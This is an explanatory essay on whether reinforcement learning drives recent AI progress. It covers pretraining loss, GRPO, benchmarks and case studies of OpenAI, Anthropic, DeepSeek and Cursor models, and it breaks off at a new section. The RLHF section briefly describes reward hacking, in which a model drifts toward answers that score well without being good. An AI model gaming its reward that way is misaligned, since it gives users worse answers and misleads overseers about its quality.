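# Is reinforcement learning the main driver of recent AI progress?

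## How is a language model trained, and where does reinforcement learning come in?

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. Systems such as ChatGPT and Claude write by drawing one token from those probabilities, adding it to the text and repeating. The probabilities depend on the network's parameters, billions of numbers that developers adjust in stages to train the model. In most stages, the model learns to imitate existing text. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model writes its own attempts at a task, a person or program scores them, and the training algorithm makes the high-scoring attempts more probable.

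Since late 2024, many researchers and companies have credited most of the recent progress in AI to one form of reinforcement learning (RL), in which a model trains on tasks whose answers a program can check. To judge that claim, readers need some knowledge of the other stages of training, because RL almost always starts from a model that has already learned a great deal from them.

### Pretraining and its loss

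Pretraining comes first and has usually been the largest stage. The developer gathers a very large body of text and trains the model to predict each token from the ones before it. The text needs no labels because the correct answer is always the next token. According to the well-known "Chinchilla" rule from 2022, the most efficient way to use a fixed training budget is to train on roughly 20 tokens of text per parameter. Developers now use far more, because a smaller model trained for longer takes less compute to run afterwards. *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) gives hundreds to thousands of tokens per parameter for recent production systems. The resulting base model holds a lot of knowledge and continues any text fluently, but it does not reliably follow instructions.

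Developers track this stage with the pretraining loss, the average of the negative log-probability that the base model gives to each next token of text it has not seen:

$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}\ln p(x_t \mid \text{all earlier tokens})$$

Here N is the number of tokens predicted, and a lower loss is better. The AI educator Raschka (2026) explains the calculation in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Suppose each word is one token, and a model gives "really" a probability of 10% after "I", then "like" 50%, then "chocolate" 2%. The negative logs are 2.30, 0.69 and 3.91, and their average, the loss, is 2.30. A better model that gave "chocolate" 16% would have a loss of 1.61.

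This quantity is also called cross-entropy loss or log-perplexity. Perplexity itself is e raised to the loss, so the two models above have perplexities of 10 and 5. A perplexity of 10 means that the first model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), treats a predictor as equivalent to a compressor, because a token with probability p takes about −log₂ p bits to store. "Chocolate" takes 5.6 bits with the first model and 2.6 with the second, so better prediction lets the text be stored in less space.

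A loss figure is hard to interpret without knowing what text it was measured on. Cotra and Denain (2026) point out in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that the figures OpenAI published in November 2026 come from a fixed held-out dataset taken from the company's own code. The commentator Mowshowitz (2026) adds in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that loss also depends on the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens. A tokenizer that cuts text into longer pieces gives the model fewer but harder predictions, which raises the average loss even if the model is just as good. Comparisons across developers therefore need a correction, which Ivanov applies before comparing 19 models in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*. Mowshowitz also makes the more basic point that the loss measures only pretraining and doesn't reflect anything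 done to the model later.

### Mid-training

Between pretraining and the later stages, developers now usually add midtraining, another round of next-token training on selected or synthetic data. According to *OctoThinker* (2025), the term reportedly comes from a mid-2024 OpenAI job advertisement and has no agreed definition. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) defines it as any phase between pretraining and post-training, typically shorter than pretraining and longer than post-training. The data leans towards code, mathematics and text formatted as instructions and answers, but still includes some general text.

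According to *ReMiT* (2026), mid-training shifts the data from general web text to a smaller, better mixture rich in code, science and reasoning, while the learning rate falls quickly to almost zero. The learning rate sets how far each training step moves the parameters, and lowering it helps the model retain what it has just learned. The model still learns only by imitation. But if the mixture includes thousands of worked solutions, the model can already be in the habit of writing out its reasoning before RL begins, and someone who sees only the finished model could easily credit RL for that habit.

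### Learning from examples and from preferences

Everything after this point is called post-training. In *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training*, Nathan Lambert (2026), who leads the research organisation Trillium Labs, divides it into three methods: supervised fine-tuning, training on human preferences, and RL with verifiable rewards.

Supervised fine-tuning again trains the model by imitation, this time on a small set of prompts paired with good answers. People may write the answers, or another model, usually a stronger one, may generate them. Training on another model's answers is called distillation.

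RL from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model for qualities, such as helpfulness, that people can recognise more easily than they can demonstrate. Later systems followed the method of OpenAI's InstructGPT (March 2022). After supervised fine-tuning, people compared pairs of answers, and OpenAI trained a second network, the reward model, to predict which answer people would prefer. An RL algorithm then adjusted the language model to write answers that the reward model scored highly.

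The weak point is the reward model, which only approximates human judgment. Train against it for long enough and the language model drifts towards answers that score well without being good, a failure known as reward hacking. The Chinese company DeepSeek ran into this with its R1 model. DeepSeek-AI (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, confined preference rewards to the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in its final RL stage, because longer use risked reward hacking. (The "human" in the name has also become loose. DeepSeek had its own earlier model judge the 66,000 pairs of answers behind its helpfulness reward.)

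### RL on verifiable tasks

Some tasks do not need a reward model. A program can compare the answer to a math problem with the known solution, or run code against tests. RL on verifiable tasks, which papers call RLVR, uses these checks as the reward. People who credit RL with the progress since 2024 usually mean this kind of RL.

The best-documented algorithm is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which researchers at DeepSeek published in 2024. Its basic cycle has four steps:

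1. Take a question with a checkable answer and let the current model write a group of answers to it. The sampling is random, so the answers differ. DeepSeek used 16 per question for R1.
2. Check each answer with a program. In the simplest version a right answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one 0.
3. Compute each answer's advantage, which is its reward minus the group's mean reward, divided by the group's standard deviation.
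4. Adjust the parameters so that answers with a positive advantage become more probable and answers with a negative one less probable, in proportion to the advantage.

As a formula, the advantage of answer i in a group with rewards r₁ to r_G is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Take a group of eight answers of which two are right. The mean reward is 2/8 = 0.25. The standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) = 0.433. Each right answer gets (1 − 0.25)/0.433, or about +1.73, and each wrong one gets (0 − 0.25)/0.433, or about −0.58. The two pushes up and the six pushes down cancel exactly, so the algorithm moves probability from the failures to the successes. Other results for a group of eight look like this:

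| Right answers | Mean | Standard deviation | Advantage if right | Advantage if wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | none to reward | 0 |
| 1 | 0.125 | 0.331 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.433 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | 0.875 | 0.331 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 1 | 0 | 0 | none to punish |

A lone success gets the strongest push upwards, and a lone failure the strongest push down.

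The group mean replaces a separate network that older algorithms used to estimate the expected reward. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the algorithm behind InstructGPT, uses what the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes as an additional copy of the model, which predicts at every token how much reward is still to come. GRPO drops that copy and estimates the expected reward from the other answers to the same question. This saves memory and computation, but the model has to write many answers to every question.

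GRPO keeps two of its predecessor's methods for limiting how much training changes the model. The first limits how much the algorithm can gain from changing an answer's probability in one update. In *Experience Augmented Policy Optimization for LLM Reasoning* (2026), for example, the algorithm gains nothing more once a probability has risen by 28% or fallen by 20%. The second is a penalty for moving too far from a reference copy of the model, though some later variants leave it out.

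The basic algorithm gives a single score to a whole answer. If a solution has nine correct steps and a mistake in the tenth, all ten become less probable. Correct steps become more probable only because, over very many groups of answers, they appear more often in right answers than in wrong ones, so the model has to generate a lot of answers. By the figures in DeepSeek's paper, the first version of its model went through 10,400 training steps of 512 answers each, or about 5.3 million answers.

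### When every answer is wrong

In the top row of the table, all eight answers are wrong, so every reward equals the mean, every advantage is zero, and the group provides no signal for updating the parameters. The same happens when all eight are right. *RePO* (2025) lists this as one of GRPO's limitations on tasks that are much too easy or much too hard, and the training setup in *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) leaves such groups out of its updates.

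How often a group of attempts contains no success depends on how good the model already is. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, then G independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^G. At p = 25%, eight attempts all fail about 10% of the time. Sixteen attempts all fail 85% of the time at p = 1%, and 98% of the time at p = 0.1%. So RL with a plain right-or-wrong reward works on problems the model can already solve occasionally. It may also help with problems the model fails today, because practice on easier problems changes the same parameters and may raise p above zero on harder ones. Researchers disagree about how far this effect goes.

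*Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning* (Agashe, Srinivasa and colleagues, 2026) shows the difficulty in practice. The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model to program in Q, a language for financial databases that is rare in public code. Before RL, the model solved none of the test problems, and only 3% of its output was valid Q. The reward gave partial credit for each test passed, so a program could earn some reward without solving the whole problem. After ordinary GRPO, 89% of the output was valid Q, but the model solved only 5% of the problems. The researchers then repeated the training with a few solved examples in some of the prompts, often at first and never by the end. This time the model solved 26% of the problems when tested without examples. Both runs used the same RL algorithm, but the examples helped the model produce programs worth reinforcing more often.

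### Chain of thought and inference compute

A chain of thought is the text a model writes before its answer, in which it may try a method, check a result, or switch approaches. During training, DeepSeek prompted its model to write its reasoning before its answer, and based the reward only on whether the answer was correct and the format was right. This kind of RL therefore reinforces whatever reasoning tends to end in a correct answer, without anyone having to specify what good reasoning looks like.

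Inference compute is the computation a model uses to answer, and it grows with the number of tokens the model writes. DeepSeek's model wrote longer chains of thought as training went on, although it was not directly rewarded for length. When the company raised the limit from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens per answer late in the run, both length and accuracy jumped. This makes RL hard to evaluate, because it changes the model's parameters and also leads the model to use more compute on each question, and a benchmark score combines the two effects.

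### How researchers measure the result

The simplest score is pass@1, the chance that a single attempt is correct, which testers usually estimate by averaging over several attempts. Scores that allow more attempts run higher. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), the announcement of the company's o1 model, gives three figures for the 2024 AIME, a hard American mathematics exam for high-school students. o1 averaged 74% with one attempt per problem. It reached 83% when OpenAI took the most common answer among 64 attempts, and 93% when a trained scoring function picked from 1,000. All three describe one model, so a comparison between models has to hold the number of attempts fixed. (A related measure, pass@k, is the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct.)

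A single benchmark becomes less useful for comparing models as they approach full marks. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research group Epoch AI, combines 41 benchmarks into one scale. A statistical model estimates the difficulty of each benchmark and the capability of each AI model together, using cases where several models were tested on the same benchmarks. Epoch AI arbitrarily set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so only differences between scores are meaningful. When the index came out, a gain of 5 points roughly matched a doubling of the time horizon, described next. The ECI inherits the flaws of the benchmarks it combines, including the fact that some developers tune their models to well-known ones.

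The time horizon is a measure from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR pays skilled professionals to do software, machine-learning and security tasks, records how long they take, runs AI models on the same tasks, and fits a curve of each model's success rate against human time. A model's horizon is the task length at which its curve crosses 50%. That length indicates how hard the task is, not how long the AI works on it. The 50% is an average across tasks of that length, not the chance of success on each one. For GPT-5, which has a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that the model always solved about a third of the tasks near that length, never solved another third, and was inconsistent on the rest. By May 2026 the task set was too easy to measure the best models well, and METR warned that readings above 16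 hours were unreliable. That November, METR's Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models' abilities relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure.

The ECI and the time horizon both measure finished systems, so a rise in either could come from any training stage or from longer chains of thought. A rise in METR's time horizon could also come from changes to the scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools and runs it step by step.

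### From o1 to the present

OpenAI announced o1 on September 12, 2024, with two charts. One showed accuracy on the AIME rising steadily as more computation was used for RL, and the other showed it rising as more was used for thinking at answer time. OpenAI did not publish its method, but DeepSeek published one in January 2025, along with its model. DeepSeek's first version, R1-Zero, went straight from the base model to RL, with no supervised fine-tuning in between. It reasoned well but was hard to read and mixed English with Chinese, so DeepSeek alternated fine-tuning and RL for the finished R1. It fine-tuned the model on a few thousand examples, applied RL, fine-tuned it again on what the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024, since revised) puts at about 800,000 samples, and then applied RL again. Other developers quickly took up the approach, and by June 2026 Microsoft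 AI (2026) had reported 97% on the 2025 AIME for its own reasoning model, MAI-Thinking-1. Training recipes have since become more complicated, and Lambert describes a 2026 pattern in which a developer trains several specialist models with RL and distills them into one. Lambert also reproduces an estimate by the analysis firm SemiAnalysis that post-training and RL went from 5% of Anthropic and OpenAI's combined computing power in the first quarter of 2024 to 55% in the last quarter of 2026, while pretraining went from 67% to 7%. The later quarters are projections, and because total computing power grew enormously over the period, the amount used for pretraining may not have fallen.

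## What exactly is being claimed?

The claim that RL drives AI progress can mean at least four things, each of which requires different evidence. People who argue about it are often defending different versions of the claim.

1. RL was necessary: without it, the gains since late 2024 would not have happened. The best evidence against this would be a model that reached the same level with no RL on verifiable tasks anywhere in its history. A model distilled from an RL-trained teacher doesn't qualify, because someone had to run RL on the teacher.
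2. RL accounts for the largest share of the gains. To show this, someone would have to compare old and new base models, each with and without RL, over a stated period and on a stated measure.
3. RL gives the best return on the next unit of compute. The test is to spend the same extra compute on RL, on pretraining and on longer answers, and compare the results.
4. RL will drive future progress. The evidence here concerns whether gains continue as RL compute grows, whether developers can find enough checkable tasks, and whether skills learned on those tasks carry over to work that no program can check.

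Saying that RL was necessary for recent progress is a weak claim, because several causes can all be necessary at once. RL needs a base model that sometimes succeeds, so pretraining was necessary too. A high return on the next dollar spent on RL is also little evidence of how much RL has contributed so far. If companies have spent almost nothing on a method, it can offer the best return available and still have contributed very little.

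### Who has claimed what

In January 2025, days after DeepSeek released R1, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that companies had mainly scaled up pretraining from 2020 to 2023. In 2024, he wrote, RL on chains of thought became "a new focus of scaling" and greatly improved performance on mathematics, competitive programming and similar tasks with objective answers. His argument was mostly that companies had spent so little on RL that going from $100,000 to $1 million was "enough to get huge gains", and that several could build a good reasoning model if they started from a strong pretrained one. Amodei did not give RL the largest share of the credit, and considered DeepSeek's base model, V3, the real innovation and R1 much less interesting as engineering.

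Amodei expected this period of easy gains to end quickly as companies spent more. SemiAnalysis projects that post-training and RL will take up more than half of Anthropic's and OpenAI's computing power at the end of 2026. If that is right, any high returns from RL at that point can't be explained by its being nearly untried.

Popular accounts in early 2025 did not separate the four claims. In 2023, GPT-4 had barely beaten random guessing on a test of PhD-level science questions, and a year later o1 roughly matched people with doctorates in the field. DeepSeek's RL stage had probably cost about $1 million, so the largest companies could afford a thousand times more RL. They would not run out of data, because a model's correct solutions could help train its successor. This is a good argument for expecting more progress from RL, but it is weaker as an explanation of past progress, since o1 had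 a newer base model than GPT-4 and spent far longer on each question.

Dylan Patel and AJ (2025) of SemiAnalysis made a blunter claim in *Scaling Reinforcement Learning*. Reasoning models were getting better and cheaper, and they wrote that "Reinforcement learning (RL) is the reason for this progress". They thought RL might be the last new training paradigm needed before artificial general intelligence. They reported that companies still spent little on RL compared with pretraining, which is consistent with RL giving a high return, but they pointed to costs that a compute budget leaves out. One RL stage for Alibaba's Qwen model used fewer than 4,000 questions with answers. Each question had to be new to the model and as hard as possible while still solvable. Finding such questions takes many runs of the model and sometimes paid experts.

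The best-known claim about RL's share of recent AI progress comes from Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI. In *2025 LLM Year in Review*, published on December 19, 2025, Karpathy wrote that RL on verifiable tasks had become a major new stage of training, that it offered "high capability/$", and that most of the year's progress came from it. According to Karpathy, RL used compute that companies had meant for pretraining, so models stayed about the same size while RL runs grew much longer. Raschka, in *The State Of LLMs 2025*, agrees that reasoning models and RL dominated development that year. However, the area developers worked on most did not necessarily produce most of the gains.

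Mowshowitz reads OpenAI's loss figures as showing that the company's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and the shift to reasoning models, with the larger GPT-4.5 as the exception. In this reading, pretraining began to improve again with GPT-5.3. Cotra and Denain calculate that OpenAI's pretraining loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. Karpathy's statement could therefore be right about 2025 but wrong about 2026.

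### Returns and forecasts

Companies' choices are some evidence about returns, but companies made those choices under pressure. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* considers why OpenAI focused on post-training a smaller model when it already had a much larger one. Scaling up post-training takes many experiments, which are slower and more expensive on a large model, and high-quality data, which takes time to design and collect. OpenAI was short of time because Anthropic's models were beating its own at coding and customers had been expecting a GPT-5 since 2023. The choice suggests that post-training a smaller model was the best way to get a better product by a deadline, but the larger model might have been the better investment if OpenAI had had another year.

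The forecast has drawn the most direct objections. *AI in 2025* predicts that scaling RL further will help less than it did that year, because RL is inefficient. The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord tries to quantify the inefficiency in the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025). In pretraining, every token gives the model something to learn from, about 3 bits of information by Ord's estimate once training is well under way. In RL with a right-or-wrong reward, a whole attempt yields at most one bit, and it yields that much only when the model succeeds half the time:

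$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

Here p is the chance of success. The result of an attempt carries 1 bit of information when p is 50% and 0.47 bits when p is 10%. An attempt of 10,000 tokens therefore provides at most 0.0001 bits per token, about 30,000 times less than pretraining. For an agent that writes a million tokens before it succeeds or fails, the ratio is about 3 million to 1.

Ord cautions that these are upper limits on what a model could learn, that a bit about whether a solution worked may be far more useful than a bit about the wording of a hasty internet comment, and that partial credit can raise the limit. RL had also clearly worked. Ord guesses that it makes models very good at what they practise without the broad side benefits of pretraining, which gave GPT-3 and GPT-4 skills that even their developers had not expected. One test of this forecast is whether RL on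 mathematics and code improves models at things nobody trained them on. Beren Millidge, chief technology officer of the AI company Zyphra, was more hopeful in *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement*, a discussion hosted by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026). Millidge could imagine AI that masters everything people put into a benchmark or a training environment and still falls short in the real world, but thought it unlikely, because RL already generalises to some extent in practice.

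### Rival explanations

Other researchers mainly credit something else. Ord argues in *How Well Does RL Scale?* that most of the gain comes from longer thinking, and that the improvement at a fixed answer length is "not enough to drive AI progress". Pachocki says the intelligence comes from pretraining and the other methods mostly harness it. Millidge (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, attributes a large share of recent gains to data, as developers moved from barely curated web text to synthetic text aimed at the tasks they test models on.

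RL could play a large role under any of these views. A model may need RL before it can make good use of longer thinking, and RL may work better on a base model trained on better data. If so, the causes multiply each other's effects, and dividing the credit among them becomes a separate problem.

### Why RL's share has no single value

Take an invented example. A developer has an old and a new base model, and tests each with and without RL on the same benchmark:

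| | Without RL | With RL |
|---|---|---|
| Old base | 20 | 50 |
| New base | 30 | 90 |

The whole gain, from 20 to 90, is 70 points. If the developer adds RL first, the score goes from 20 to 50, so RL gets credit for 30 points, or 43% of the gain. If the developer improves the base first, the score goes from 20 to 30 and RL then takes it to 90, so RL gets credit for 60 points, or 86%. The four scores are the same in both cases, and only the order of the improvements differs.

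Asking what would be lost without each cause doesn't tell us how to divide the credit. The final system would lose 60 points without RL and 40 without the better base, and those losses add up to 100 points, more than the total gain of 70.

The credit is hard to divide because the two improvements interact. RL alone adds 30 points to the old base's score and the better base alone adds 10, but together they add 70. The extra 30 points appear only when the developer has both, and no measurement can show which of the two they belong to. A common convention, the Shapley value from game theory, averages each improvement's contribution over every order in which the two could be added. In effect, it splits the extra 30 points equally, which gives RL 45 of the 70 points, or 64%. That rule is reasonable, but preferring another isn't a factual mistake.

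Researchers can measure how strongly real causes interact. Dwarkesh Podcast's *Pretraining progress is mostly data* reports an experiment that trained small models on different combinations of training data and model designs from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12.0 times more compute-efficient, and better designs made it 3.7 times more efficient. The two seemed mostly independent, since adding their effects explained 88% of the variance in test scores. But there could still be an interaction large enough to matter. In the invented example above, adding the effects explains 92% of the variance, and RL's share still ranges from 43% to 86%. The experiment also did not include RL.

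Ivanov has estimated something like a share. Ivanov fitted the ECI scores of 19 open-weight reasoning models (models whose parameters anyone can download) to the pretraining loss of each one's base model and its release date. At a fixed loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, while the best open-weight models as a group improved by 13.3. The ratio is 52%, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% to 75%. So about half the pace would remain if base models stopped getting better at prediction. RL does not change the pretraining loss, so any contribution from RL to Ivanov's trend should be in that half, along with those from longer thinking, better fine-tuning and distillation. The fitted equation also adds the effects of loss and time, which means assuming that a year of other improvements raises scores by the same amount on a weak base model as on a strong one.

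### What else changes along with RL

Anyone who credits a gain to RL has to deal with six other explanations.

- Inference compute usually rises along with RL, and even the vocabulary mixes the two. The software developer Simon Willison (2025) gives "reasoning", inference scaling and RL on verifiable tasks as three names for the same revolution.
- Mid-training and other work on data were already paying off. tmychow, in *Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting*, observes that models such as GPT-4o matched or beat GPT-4 at a quarter to an eighth of its size, and credits better data late in training, synthetic instructions and preference training. Developers could keep improving all of these while they added RL.
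- Distillation lets one model inherit what another learned. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) compares three estimates of how quickly the compute needed for a given result halves. They come out at 8, 6 and 7½ months, but the agreement hides different causes, and distillation is one of them.
- The base model often changes between releases, and outsiders may not know whether it has. By Mowshowitz's reading, OpenAI's pretraining improved hugely between GPT-5.2 and GPT-6.2, so a comparison of those two products can't isolate RL.
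- The scaffold can change what a model is able to do during a test. In February 2025 OpenAI's deep research agent scored about 27% on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard academic questions, against 9% for o1. The agent could browse the web and run code.
- The choice of benchmark can favour RL. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* warns that its measures lean towards programming and mathematics, which are natural targets for RL. Progress on other work may have been slower.

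Benchmark choice affects how progress is measured, while the other five factors and RL make six possible causes of it. If each cause has an old and a new version, there are 64 systems to test and 720 orders in which to add the changes. Developers have published nothing close to this full set of tests for a leading model, but some have released models built on the same base model, and comparing those holds one of the six causes constant.

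## What happens when the base model is kept and only the RL grows?

A clean test of RL would give copies of one base model different amounts of RL, keep every other stage of training the same, and hold all the copies to the same answer length. Commercial releases come closest to this when an old and a new model share a base. If the new model is more capable, better pretraining can't be the reason, but differences in answer length or the other training stages could be, and these are hard to rule out.

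### GPT-4o, o1 and o3

The most cited pair is GPT-4o and o3, which have almost the same pretraining loss according to OpenAI's figures. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), compared such losses with capability scores to argue that capping pretraining loss would be a poor way to slow AI down. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, lists the values in Kaplan's charts. The last column here adds the scores that Epoch AI itself publishes.

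| Model | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's version of the ECI | Epoch AI's ECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 | 128.8 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 | 142.7 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 | 147.1 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 | 137.6 |

Faisal (2026) points out in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* that the much-quoted scores of 127 for GPT-4o and 149 for o3 come from Anthropic's internal version of the index. The gap is 22 points on that version and 18 on Epoch AI's, but the conclusion is the same with either. Epoch AI's 90% intervals are far from overlapping, at 124.2 to 130.7 for GPT-4o and 145.3 to 148.5 for o3. At the rough early rate of five points per doubling of the time horizon, 18 points is between three and four doublings, and OpenAI released the two models only 11 months apart.

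GPT-4o and o1 have the same loss to three decimals, as they would if they shared a base, because a fixed model tested on a fixed text gives practically the same loss every time. The loss for o3 differs from theirs by 0.002, which is only about a month of progress at the pace that Cotra and Denain calculate for 2022 to 2025. But the difference suggests that o3 started from a slightly different model, perhaps the same base with some newer data added.

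OpenAI measured these losses on its own code, and two base models with the same loss on code could differ on other material. That worry seems minor, since Ivanov found that losses on code, web text and other material correlate strongly across open-weight models. Mowshowitz mentions a concern that the chart may not correct for OpenAI's change of tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, but that change came before all the models in the table.

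The evidence that GPT-5 kept o3's base model is weaker. Mowshowitz reads OpenAI's chart as showing little difference in pretraining from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2, so GPT-5 may well use that base or an updated version of it. But separately trained base models of similar quality would also have similar losses.

The score on Epoch AI's index rose by 14 points from GPT-4o to o1 and by about 4 more from o1 to o3. OpenAI reported that it raised both RL training compute and the amount of reasoning at answer time by an order of magnitude between o1 and o3, so the 4-point gain reflects both increases. The two effects are even harder to separate between GPT-4o and o1, because GPT-4o answers more or less directly, while o1 was OpenAI's first model to reason at length and introduced RL on chains of thought at the same time.

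Routine post-training is a less likely explanation for o1's higher score. OpenAI updated GPT-4o twice in 2024 on the old base model, and its score on Epoch AI's index rose only from 128.8 in May to 129.4 in November. The full o1 came out a month later and scored 13 points higher. The comparison is imperfect because OpenAI may have tuned the GPT-4o updates for chat rather than benchmarks.

GPT-4.5 is roughly the opposite case. It had a better base model, with a clearly lower loss, but OpenAI released it without long reasoning. It scored about 9 points above GPT-4o on Epoch AI's index and 5 points below o1. A cap on loss would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before it stopped the more capable o3, which is Kaplan's main point.

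Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, concludes from the scores of 127 and 149 that much of the gain came from RL. That is probably right, but the scores show only that OpenAI got an 18-point gain from changes made after pretraining, including changes in how long the model thinks.

### Claude models with equal losses

Anthropic's series contains a similar case. 机器之心 gives the same loss, 0.279, for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, its October 2024 update (which users nicknamed 3.6) and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They score 130, 132.9 and 140.5 on Anthropic's index, and Epoch AI gives them 130, 134.3 and 141.8. Scores rose 10 to 12 points in eight months with no visible change in the base model.

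This series has an intermediate step that OpenAI's lacks. The October update still answered directly, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet could think at length first. On Epoch AI's numbers, the update added about 4 points and the reasoning model another 7 or 8, so a good part of the gain came before long thinking was available. The split is rough, because the 90% interval for the October model runs from 129.9 to 138.7. The cause of the 4-point gain is also unclear, since Anthropic could have produced it with RL on short answers, better fine-tuning data, or both.

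The next candidate is a pair from 2026, Mythos Preview and Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's system card, its report on a model's abilities and risks, Mythos 5 and Fable 5 are two configurations of one model. Fable 5 is for general use and has extra safeguards that block high-risk work in biology and cybersecurity. In Kaplan's chart, Mythos Preview, from April, and Fable 5, from June, both have a loss of 0.250. A reader commenting on *Seth Lifland's Shortform* (2026) takes the equal losses as confirmation that the two Mythos models came from the same pretraining run.

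The guess is reasonable but unconfirmed. Fable 5.1, which Anthropic released in August, has a loss of 0.248, so models with different losses can be very close on this scale, and two separate runs could round to the same value. The system card calls Mythos 5 "a new large language model", which doesn't settle the question, since a company can make a new model from an old base.

The size of the improvement is also unknown. Anthropic described Mythos 5 as the most capable model it had ever trained, so it evidently saw some advance on the Preview. 机器之心 reports a score of 169.9 for Fable 5 on Anthropic's index but none for Mythos Preview. A score from another source would not be a safe substitute, because figures for the same model vary. Epoch AI puts Fable 5 at 162.5, more than 7 points below Anthropic's figure, and another reader of Lifland's post notes that Anthropic's figures for Mythos 5.2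 and Fable 5.2 differ by about 2 points between two of its own documents. The Mythos pair may become good evidence if Anthropic says more about it, but for now it can't be used to estimate what post-training added.

### DeepSeek's models

For OpenAI and Anthropic, outsiders have to infer the shared base from a loss figure, but DeepSeek named its base, DeepSeek-V3-Base, and published its method. R1-Zero is also the case in which the fewest other things changed, because DeepSeek applied RL directly to that base.

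The model solved 15.6% of the 2024 AIME problems on a single attempt at the start of training and 77.9% by the end, according to the version of DeepSeek's paper that *Nature* published in September 2025. The preprint from that January gave 71.0% for the final score. The exam has 30 problems in total, so the *Nature* figures amount to about 5 problems solved at the start and about 23 at the end. DeepSeek gave the model no worked solutions during this stage.

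This is the best evidence in the section that RL itself can produce a large gain, though the starting point makes the gain look larger than it is. Some of the early improvement came from learning to work through a problem and finish with an answer in the expected format, which a raw base model doesn't reliably do. DeepSeek-V3, the chat model that DeepSeek made from the same base, scored 39.2% on the same exam, so R1-Zero's advantage over it is 39 points, compared with 62 over the base model. DeepSeek's technical report on V3 describes distilling reasoning into it from an R1-type model, so RL influenced V3 too. R1-Zero's answers also grew much longer during training, so its final score includes whatever the extra thinking contributed.

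The gain looks much smaller on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines competition mathematics with many other kinds of test. The score rises from 133.1 for DeepSeek-V3 to 139.7 for the finished R1. Competition mathematics is close to ideal for RL because its answers can be checked. R1 also isolates the effect of RL less well than R1-Zero does, because DeepSeek also fine-tuned R1.

DeepSeek kept using the same base, which makes its later models unusually informative. In March 2025 it released an update of V3 that still answered without a long chain of thought. Epoch AI scores it at 137.1, so better post-training alone closed about 60% of the gap between the original V3 and R1. DeepSeek said the update borrowed RL techniques from R1, so this gain shouldn't be counted as progress without RL. In May it updated R1, using the same December 2024 base and more compute for post-training, and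 the score rose from 139.7 to 142.0. DeepSeek reported that accuracy on the 2025 AIME went from 70% to 87.5%, while the model's thinking on each problem nearly doubled, from an average of 12,000 tokens to 23,000.

### Cursor's Composer

The Composer models from Cursor, which makes a code editor with built-in AI, are the closest thing to a commercial experiment on the amount of RL. Cursor had already used RL in a range of development environments to specialise the first Composer for software engineering, so that model is not an RL-free baseline. For Composer 1.5, released in February 2026, the company kept the same pretrained model and scaled RL up 20 times, according to the summary of its announcement in Plushcap's *Introducing Composer 1.5*. Digital Applied's *Cursor Composer 1.5* (2026) adds that post-training had by then used more compute than pretraining.

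Composer 1.5 scored 47.9% on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of tasks that an agent carries out in a computer's command line. The first Composer scored 40.0%, according to Cursor's later comparison of its models. In the same comparison, the first Composer scored 38.0% and Composer 1.5 scored 44.2% on CursorBench, the company's own test of software work. Twenty times as much RL came with gains of about 8 points on Terminal-Bench 2.0 and 6 points on CursorBench.

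Those gains are real but modest for such a large increase in RL. One reason may be that Composer 1 had already made the easy improvements from RL. Another may be that Cursor was not aiming for the highest possible score. In its release message, which TestingCatalog's *Cursor launches Composer 1.5 with upgrades for complex tasks* (2026) reproduces, Cursor recommended the model for its balance between intelligence and speed, and the model thinks only briefly on easy problems.

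The comparison also has the usual flaw that RL and inference compute changed in the same release. Composer 1.5 introduced thinking tokens, which the model uses to reason about a user's code and plan its next steps. The 20-fold figure describes only the increase in RL.

### What else can change on a fixed base

Longer answers are the most visible complication, and they appear in nearly every case above. Others are harder for outsiders to detect.

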